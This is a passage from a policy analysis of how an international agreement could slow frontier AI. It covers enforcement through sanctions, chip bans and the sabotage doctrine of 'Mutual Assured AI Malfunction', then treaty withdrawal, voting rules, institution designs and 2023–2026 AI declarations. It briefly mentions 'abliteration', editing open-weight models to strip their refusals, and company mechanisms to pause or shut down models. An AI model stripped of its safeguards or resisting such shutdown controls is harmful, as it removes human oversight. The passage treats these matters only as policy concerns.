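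Lenders and insurers might also react to a listing. Filling a 50-megawatt data centre with 42,000 chips at $30,000 each costs about $1.3 billion. If a listing raised the interest rate on that sum by one percentage point, the operator would pay about $13 million more a year, and a company choosing between Batam and Johor might choose Johor. Singapore would have even more to lose because it markets itself as a trusted hub.

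The procedure is slow, however. The decision comes 27 weeks after the visit and is followed by a year to improve, so the whole process takes 18 months, long enough for several generations of models. A list therefore works much better for enforcing ongoing duties, such as keeping the chip register or identifying customers, than for responding to a forbidden training run, which needs an answer within days.

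It would also have little effect on the two leading countries, China and the United States. Huawei would not stop supplying Chinese laboratories just because foreign experts had rated China poorly, and most of the companies that would have to shun the United States are American.

### Chips, cloud access and sanctions

Governments could do more than publish a list. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly each measure would push each government to comply if other countries actually used it.

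| Measure | Singapore | Australia | Indonesia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Ban on chip exports | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Very weak |
| Loss of cloud and model access | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Threat of sabotage | Moderate, as a host | Weak | Moderate, as a host | Uncertain | Uncertain |

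**A ban on chip exports** affects a country's future AI work more than its current work, because the chips it already has keep working. At the rate used earlier for an H100, 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A country that had installed that many before losing its supply could break the agreement many times before the shortage mattered. Indonesia has few chips, so a ban would be more serious for its plans than for its current work.

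China presents a different difficulty because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since October 2022, regardless of what China did about AI safety. A penalty encourages a country to comply only if complying would end the penalty, so an offer to relax the controls might now persuade Beijing more than a threat to tighten them. China can also retaliate. When it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April 2025, some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production within weeks.

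In principle, even the United States depends on foreign suppliers, because TSMC makes its best chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, so it is unlikely to cut off the United States.

**Cutting off cloud and model access** is much faster. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, and banks in Singapore and Sydney would notice losing their cloud services the same day. Indonesian developers could move some work to Chinese open-weight models and lose perhaps a few months of progress. China already relies mainly on its own models. Each cutoff also gives other customers a reason to find a supplier that cannot be ordered to drop them, so the threat probably works best if governments rarely carry it out.

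**Sanctions** have a mixed record with these countries. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China imposed tariffs or informal bans on Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods worth about A$20 billion a year. Australia did not back down. Many exporters found other buyers, and China had lifted most of the restrictions by 2024. It never restricted iron ore, because its own steel mills needed it.

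Indonesia has also resisted, keeping its ban on nickel-ore exports after a World Trade Organization panel ruled against it in November 2022. It appealed to a body that had no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment. Singapore would find such a ruling harder to resist because its trade is about three times the size of its economy.

The United States and China can hurt each other badly without either giving way. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. Both reduced them a month later.

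### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher form of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, because the winner might dominate everyone else or lose control of it. A state that saw a rival trying would therefore sabotage the project. It might start by spying, then have insiders quietly spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

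If every government expected this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to say clearly what would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities.

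The idea is appealing because it needs no treaty and might restrain China and the United States, which the other measures barely affect. But it depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a project close to superintelligence may look like any other large data centre. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" in 2025. A government could attack a harmless project out of nervousness, or complacently wait until a dangerous project's weights had been copied elsewhere.

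Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy within days. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but a threat to bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia is hard to believe because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. MAIM would also require a country to strike first in peacetime, which mutual assured destruction deters countries from doing.

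The threat could also undermine inspections. A government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its data centres. Iran, for example, suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after American and Israeli strikes in June 2025. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since defended deterrence as the best option available. That may be true between governments that refuse to negotiate, but deterrence would be a poor basis for an agreement that requires governments to open their data centres to each other.

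Singapore, Australia and Indonesia could not credibly threaten such attacks, but their territory could become a target. If an American company moved a suspicious training run to Singapore, the data centre would be within a few kilometres of homes. Singapore's government would therefore have a strong reason to turn the company away. Australia, as an American ally, might judge that risk differently.

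### When a country leaves

A country under pressure may leave the agreement instead of complying. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, North Korea announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period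 in 1993.

Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. North Korea now has an estimated 50 warheads. It has been under heavy sanctions for two decades, and FATF still asks every country to take countermeasures against it.

Notice periods can give other parties more time to respond than they had with North Korea, provided that the departing country stays bound and inspectors stay in place until the notice expires. A country with 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If it could leave at once, the others would have about a month to respond. Three months' notice would give them about four months, and a year's notice, as under the Montreal Protocol, about thirteen. They would still have to act in that time, which the Security Council did not do over North Korea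 in 2003.

An agreement could also make leaving less attractive. A country that left could still be held responsible for earlier violations, and have to return or switch off any chips it had bought as a member. Suppliers could make this easier by leasing chips instead of selling them. Such terms would affect Indonesia, which imports its AI chips, much more than China, which makes its own, or the United States, which designs most of the world's. When the United States left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, it gave the required six months' notice, and Russia could not make it stay.

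## Who sets and changes the rules

A government is more likely to stay in an agreement if it has some say in changes to the rules. An AI agreement would need to change its rules often, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Somebody must therefore have the power to lower a compute limit, and countries as different as Singapore and China must agree on how much each vote counts.

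### Five ways to decide

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Singapore, with 6 million people, has the same voting power as China, with 1.4 billion. The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by how much money each country puts in. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes there, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a binding decision. The Council held briefings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024 but did not vote at either, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Montreal Protocol uses a double majority, which requires a proposal to win a majority in each of two groups of countries.

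The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes Indonesia and Singapore, normally decides by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if nobody objects. In July 2012 its foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, which chaired the meeting, would not accept wording on disputes in the South China Sea.

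When a group decides by consensus, each member knows the others cannot outvote it, but no member has to ratify the result. In 2002 ASEAN's members signed an agreement on smoke from forest fires, much of which drifts from Indonesia to Singapore. Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014.

Consensus gets harder to reach as a group grows. If each of ASEAN's 11 members independently had a 90% chance of accepting a stricter AI limit, the chance that all 11 would accept it would be about 31%. The real odds are better because governments bargain, but bargaining often weakens the text.

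### One proposal under three rules

Suppose the United States, China, Singapore, Australia and Indonesia have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone proposes lowering the limit to 10²⁴.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Who can block | If only China objects | If only Singapore and Indonesia object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Two-thirds, so four of the five | Any two countries | Passes | Fails |
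| Votes weighted by size of economy | Two-thirds of the weight | The United States or China alone | Fails | Passes |
| Double majority | Four of the five, with a majority of the frontier countries (the United States and China) and of the other three | The United States or China alone, or any two of the others | Fails | Fails |

The United States, with an economy of roughly $31 trillion, would have 58% of the weighted votes, and China, with roughly $19 trillion, would have 35%. Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would share the remaining 7%. Even if all three sided with the United States, the four countries would have only 65%, just short of two-thirds. Under this rule, the votes of Singapore, Australia and Indonesia would never change a result.

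The double majority gives Singapore, Australia and Indonesia some power, but how much depends largely on how negotiators draw the groups. The Montreal Protocol classes China, Indonesia and Singapore as developing countries. Under this grouping, Australia could block the AI proposal alone because it would be one of only two countries in its group. China could not block it alone because Indonesia and Singapore could outvote it within their group.

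But China could leave if it lost the vote. If a limit on frontier training needs both leading countries to work, each can already block it by leaving, so a formal veto over it would give them little extra power. They have a much weaker claim to a veto over other decisions, such as which countries get help with compute.

### Seats for the most advanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves board seats for technically advanced countries but doesn't give them a veto. Its Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The outgoing board designates 13 members as the most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. These must include at least one from each of eight regions. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22.

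Australia held the seat for the "most advanced" country in Southeast Asia and the Pacific on the International Atomic Energy Agency's first board in 1957, while Indonesia had to win election, according to Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*. Australia has kept its place ever since. Elected members can still affect important decisions. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Australia and Singapore in favour and Indonesia among the five members that abstained.

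Some countries objected to the reserved seats from the start. India took one of the seats in 1957, but during the negotiations a year earlier it had warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

Mayhew also describes a working group that in 1988 considered six criteria for sharing out seats: the number of states in each region, population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that no single criterion was enough. An AI board would face the same problem. A seat for Southeast Asia and the Pacific would go to Indonesia if it were allocated by population, to Singapore if by data-centre capacity, and to Australia if by financial contributions.

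Once countries have agreed how to allocate seats, the allocation is hard to change. In 1999 the agency's members approved a larger board of 43, but two-thirds of them must formally accept the change before it takes effect. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so, only eight of them since 2017, or about one a year. Because new countries keep joining the agency, the number required has risen slightly faster than that since 2007, so at this pace the amendment will never take effect.

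The amendment also requires an agreed list that places every member in a region, but some countries don't belong to one. Kazakhstan spent more than 30 years trying to join a regional group before the Far East group admitted it in 2025. Members of an AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by reviewing seats every few years under a formula fixed in advance, though a country about to lose its seat would probably dispute the data.

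### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol has a much faster way to change its limits, called an adjustment. A party must propose an adjustment at least six months before a meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus, but can approve it by a two-thirds vote if they fail.

In 1987 the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest users. Amendments published by UNEP show that in 1990 the parties replaced this condition with a double majority, so an adjustment now also needs a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. So far the parties have always reached consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could put the adjustment to a vote.

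An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice (article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They adopted another on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Each set took effect about eight months after adoption, or about 14 months after the notice given before the meeting.

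Adjustments can change the timetable only for chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In an AI agreement, lowering a cap on training compute could be an adjustment, while a first limit on the compute used to run models might need an amendment. Negotiators who expected developers to shift from one kind of compute to the other would want to list both at the start, even if they left one unlimited for now.

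The Australian and Indonesian parliaments would be agreeing in advance to limits they had not seen. They might insist on a safeguard, such as a rule that no adjustment could lower a cap more than tenfold in a year.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an institution far more powerful than the IAEA. A committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep only safer activities. The committee left out penalties because it did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office.

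President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and elder statesman, to present the plan. Baruch insisted that violations bring "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He announced this to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons instead. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to abolish the weapons before setting up the authority. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. The United States planned to give up its bombs in stages, as international control took effect.

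They also disagreed about inspection. In October a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned his government that it seemed to oppose verification altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

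On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could not put the plan into effect, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. A recollection that late is weak evidence, but the crash programme is stronger evidence. Truman refused to give up the American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build any, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed them. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither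 government was prepared to take the risks the other required.

Who acts first could be as contentious for AI as it was for the bomb in 1946, if one side had to stop training while the other kept a better model. But only the United States had the bomb then, and American and Chinese AI companies are now only months apart. Each government has something to give up, so they could at least pause on the same day.

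### Four kinds of institution

In 2023 researchers began to set out what an international body for AI might do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible institutions, which are a scientific commission, an organisation to set standards, a collaborative to give underserved countries access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review, sorts existing proposals into seven types by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits.

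Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared preventing the spread of dangerous AI, verifying limits on it, and giving an international body a monopoly on it. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. Governments have since become more interested. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

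| Institution | What it could slow | What a small state would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Nothing directly | Evidence it could not afford to collect | Almost nothing |
| Standards and inspection agency | Training above a limit, or release before tests | Findings that do not come from a great power | Some control over its data centres |
| Licensing body | Every large training run or release | A say over models built elsewhere | Freedom to train or host without permission |
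| Joint laboratory | Frontier training everywhere else | Access to the models, and places for its researchers | The right to build a rival |

**A scientific panel** would be the easiest to create, and the UN already has one. Ho and colleagues think such a panel could help if it kept politics out of its work. The panel would matter much more if its findings led to a vote. Parties to the Montreal Protocol base their adjustments on regular scientific and technical assessments, so a warning from the experts can lead to a change in the rules.

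A standards and inspection agency would set the rules for testing models and check that countries followed them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests leaving risk assessments and approvals to national regulators, while an international agency harmonises and monitors their work. A separate agreement would control the spread of advanced chips. This arrangement would suit Singapore and Australia, which already have testing institutes, better than Indonesia.

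Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. That is true of model weights but less true of large clusters of chips. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue more hopefully in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

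**A licensing body** would slow development most directly, because developers would have to wait for its approval. Under an inspection agency, they could usually go ahead as long as they followed the rules. The supervised training in the MIRI draft treaty is a kind of licence, which a team in Jakarta would need from two governments whose companies compete with it. If an elected board wrote the criteria instead, Indonesia could at least help decide the grounds for refusing a licence.

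**A joint laboratory** would do the most advanced AI training for all its members. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common model. Its members pay according to national income but have one vote each. A joint AI laboratory would slow frontier AI development only if its members also banned comparable training elsewhere. Otherwise it would be another competitor, perhaps a very fast one, because it could pool chips and researchers from many countries. The safety project that Ho and colleagues describe is less risky because it would develop ways to reduce AI's dangers, but it would need access to companies' models.

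### Too much power in one place

An institution that could stop everyone else from training powerful models could also abuse that power. A joint laboratory is the most worrying case, because whoever controlled it would have both the best models and the authority to block rivals. A licensing body could favour established companies by making applications too expensive for others. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) takes the warnings about AI seriously but argues that they should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

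In the MIRI draft, the United States and China are initially the only members of the council that sets policy and appoints the director-general. Either could block any decision, and other countries could join the debate only by invitation. Scher and colleagues compare this council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, none with a veto.

Defenders of an international body can reply that a few people already have this power. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has warned that a small group of men controls AI and that their power has hardly any limits (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it doesn't show that two governments would be safer. Two great powers that had agreed to share control would have fewer checks on them than companies, which compete with each other and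 have to obey courts.

Some safeguards would help with any of these designs. The MIRI draft limits the director-general to two four-year terms, lets the council dismiss the director-general, and forbids inspectors to take data away from a training site. Countries could go further by having separate organisations set the limits, carry out inspections and hold the models. A developer refused permission could appeal to independent judges, and a double majority could prevent the two leaders from changing the rules alone. An inspection agency with no models of its own would need the fewest of these protections, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a joint laboratory.

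### How fast a limit could change

Most of these safeguards take time, but a compute limit goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about tenfold a year. The table applies that rate to the time each institution might need to change a limit.

| Institution | How the limit changes | Likely time | Fall in compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
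| Scientific panel | It advises, and the parties vote as under the Montreal Protocol | 14 months | About 15-fold |
| Standards and inspection agency | A council adopts a new standard, as in civil aviation | About 2 years | 100-fold |
| Licensing body | Its director lowers the limit, as in the MIRI draft | A day | Almost none |
| Joint laboratory | Its managers stop their own training run | A day | Almost none |

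An ordinary treaty amendment could take longer than any of these. The IAEA's quickest change to its board, approved in October 1961, took 16 months to come into force, and the one from 1999 has still not done so.

The two fastest entries depend on powers that governments would have to grant in advance. Scher and colleagues would let the director-general change compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. An inspection agency could have the same emergency power, with the final decision left to an elected board or a double majority. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments would do well to agree on emergency procedures before one happens.

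The parties could also write a falling limit into the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting CFCs. To keep pace with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed, the limit would have to drop by about 17% a month. Countries that found this too strict would have to win a vote to stop the cuts, whereas a fixed limit would leave it to the countries that wanted a stricter one to win a vote.

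The limit could not keep falling at this rate for long, because after three years it would have dropped from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²², which is within reach of clusters too small for inspectors to find reliably. Indonesia could reasonably ask for the limit to expire at that point unless a majority of developing countries voted to renew it.

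## What existing AI agreements commit the three countries to

Between them, Singapore, Australia and Indonesia have joined about ten international initiatives on AI. None limits how much compute developers may use or requires them to wait before releasing a model. In a few, governments or companies have backed measures that could later slow AI development or release. Most offer information or help with using AI, and the American-led agreements on supply chains will probably speed up development.

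### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Computer Weekly lists Australia, Indonesia and China among the signatories, and Singapore and the United States also signed. In a passage quoted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), the governments "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Nothing in the declaration is binding on developers. The governments also promised to gather shared evidence about the risks and develop their own policies.

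Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further in Seoul in May 2024. All three countries signed their statement, but China did not. The ministers agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by AI that helped non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They also planned to work on common thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the Paris summit's declaration, on inclusive and sustainable AI, set no thresholds. All three countries signed that too, but the United States and Britain did not.

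The strongest promise in Seoul came from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional pause, but each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change them later.

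The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about how more countries could benefit from AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Participation had roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the safety content had shrunk. This fits Barrett's finding that large groups form most easily when cooperating makes little difference.

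### Advice from the UN, ASEAN and researchers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and their annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Governments can discuss the report at the dialogue but cannot adopt binding rules there. The panel would still be useful to an Indonesian minister who wanted evidence that didn't come from an American company or a British institute.

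ASEAN published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and added advice on generative AI a year later. The guide is based heavily on Singapore's voluntary framework. It advises companies to assess the risks of a system and to have people supervise it more closely where a mistake would do more harm. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement is meant to be binding. ASEAN members substantially finished negotiating it in October 2025 and planned to sign it in 2026. Its main purpose is to make electronic trade, payments and data transfers easier across the region, and its AI provisions are mostly about cooperation. If selling an AI service from Singapore to Jakarta becomes cheaper, companies will probably deploy AI sooner.

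Singapore and Australia have had a binding bilateral digital economy agreement since December 2020. It forbids either government to demand source code from the other's companies as a condition of selling software, although regulators can still ask for it in a specific investigation. This hardly affects frontier models, since neither country has a frontier developer. But the two governments have accepted firmer legal limits on inspecting software than on companies releasing it.

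In April 2025, about 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to draw up the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use. It argues that much of this research gives a company little advantage over its rivals, so competitors can share it as aircraft makers share safety information.

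The consensus does not require governments to do anything, but better ways to measure and monitor models would help inspectors under any later agreement. These methods could also weaken the case for an agreement, because a government that trusts its monitoring has less reason to make developers wait.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, a group headed by the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Anthony Albanese of Australia and Lawrence Wong of Singapore signed it at launch. No Indonesian leader did, but others can still endorse the statement (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The launch list covers 20 countries and the European Commission. The figure of 21 in the press probably counts Finland twice, because both its president and prime minister signed.

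The leaders want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. This is the clearest request for a release gate in any of these texts. If "deployment" includes use inside the company, testing would also have to come before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. But the leaders do not define the word or specify which models need testing, how long a developer must wait or what result should stop a release.

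They also address the request to companies, but only governments can make the testing mandatory, and neither Australia nor Singapore has done so. Albanese's government had set aside its proposal for mandatory guardrails nine months earlier.

The signatories could put real pressure on developers if they acted together, since their 20 countries produce about 15% of the world's output. By the same rough calculation used for market refusals, they would have to threaten a ban of about 200 days to make a 30-day wait worthwhile for a developer. If the rest of the EU joined, their share of output would rise to about 25% and the necessary ban would fall to 120 days. Indonesia would add only about one percentage point to their share.

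Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get expert help. These steps would not directly slow AI development or release, but they would make a later gate easier to run.

The leaders also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Call mentions thresholds for governments only here, and crossing one would lead to a meeting instead of a pause. If governments met a month after a model crossed a threshold, a developer with enough chips might already have trained the model's successor. To prevent this, the institution would need the power to order a temporary pause before the meeting, but the leaders do not propose giving it that power.

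Indonesia's reasons for not signing are unclear. The leaders say they want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI, which is one of Indonesia's main concerns. Stanciuc pointed out the day after the launch that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either.

### What companies promised in Paris

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together for another declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed all nine countries. Neither list included Singapore, Australia or Indonesia.

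The text was also still changing. In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list, but neither sets up an inspection body.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and the other companies that signed agreed to set up mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the Call, because it covers work that nobody outside the company has seen. But the signatories set no threshold at which a company must use these mechanisms, so a company could keep its promise without ever using them.

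The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If Britain set a standard requiring 30 days of independent testing before release, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to ignore, having signed. Singapore and Australia could do the same. The promise adds political pressure to national law, so its value depends on governments passing stricter laws than they have now.

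Governments acknowledged that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Liability could slow a release without a required waiting period. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $100 million and reduce the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Waiting would reduce the expected damage by $200 million, so a developer that had to pay for the damage would wait, while one that expected its victims to bear the cost would not. Even a liable developer might take the risk if the damage could exceed its total assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

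Most of the other commitments concern information. The signatories plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format in a shared public repository. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. Indonesian officials could read the repository without signing anything, which would help them somewhat if they wanted to check a model before buying it.

Developers also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", editing an open-weight model to remove its refusals, but they did not agree to hold back any open-weight release. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

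### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is more formal than either the Call or the Paris declaration. Its founding agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation with legal personality under international law, according to Antara News' *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). It will therefore probably hire staff and make its own agreements. Indonesia's minister Airlangga Hartarto signed the agreement three days after President Prabowo Subianto ordered it at a cabinet meeting.

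Until a country ratifies a treaty it has signed, it is usually obliged only not to undermine it. The obligations described so far are light in any case. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists principles such as "extensive consultation" and a people-centred approach, and the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds wider access to AI technology and services. Neither account mentions a limit on training, a duty to test models, inspections or a voting rule.

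WAICO therefore mainly offers help, which is what Indonesia wanted from it. Airlangga spoke of bridging the global AI divide. Wider access would speed up the use of AI. It could also bring Chinese developers more customers, whose payments would help fund the next models, but it would not necessarily speed up frontier development by much.

The organisation could still become useful for a slowdown, because China has authority over the developers of the best open-weight models. As a founding member, Indonesia could at least ask that Chinese models be tested in Indonesian before their developers publish the weights. China could refuse, but that would be hard to explain when the organisation is supposed to promote safe AI for developing countries.

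The founding signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). At least four ASEAN members have now signed: Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam.

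Kazakhstan and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control. Both governments evidently thought they could join a Chinese-led organisation in July and ask for mandatory testing in September. Indonesia could do the same.

### Agreements that could speed AI up

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Singapore and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. The members want to depend less on China and to have reliable supplies of what AI needs, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. They plan to coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology. If Australian rare earths or a chip-packaging plant in Singapore removes a bottleneck, American developers will get more computing power sooner.

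In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed on a similar effort to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. EconoTimes does not name the partners.

Protecting technology in this way could slow Chinese developers, at least until they find other suppliers. By Amodei's reasoning, a longer lead over China would also give American companies more time for caution. But this works only if the companies use the time that way, and Pax Silica's members have not promised that they will. China also has good reason to see the effort as an attempt to win the race, and to speed up its own development in response.

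To secure their supply chains, members need to know who makes chips and the materials for them, and where the chips go. An inspectorate would need much of the same information. Singapore and Australia could therefore propose that members record chip sales in a form that inspectors could use under a later agreement, although China would want to check those records itself.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

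G20 governments could negotiate over Burnham's four guardrails, but so far these contain no numbers or deadlines. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help with testing frontier models, and the British budget includes another £500 million for testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services.

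The first guardrail, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, could require shutdown mechanisms like those companies promised in Paris. The second, on openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents, would give governments information. The third, on independent checks, could delay releases most directly, but only if it is strictly worded. The fourth concerns what people use AI for, so it would do little to slow development.

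If the final text only allowed experts to examine a model "in a timely manner", a company could release the model before giving them access. Requiring a report before release, with at least 30 days for the testers, would make testing a condition of release. British officials could propose that wording in the standards they publish before Miami.

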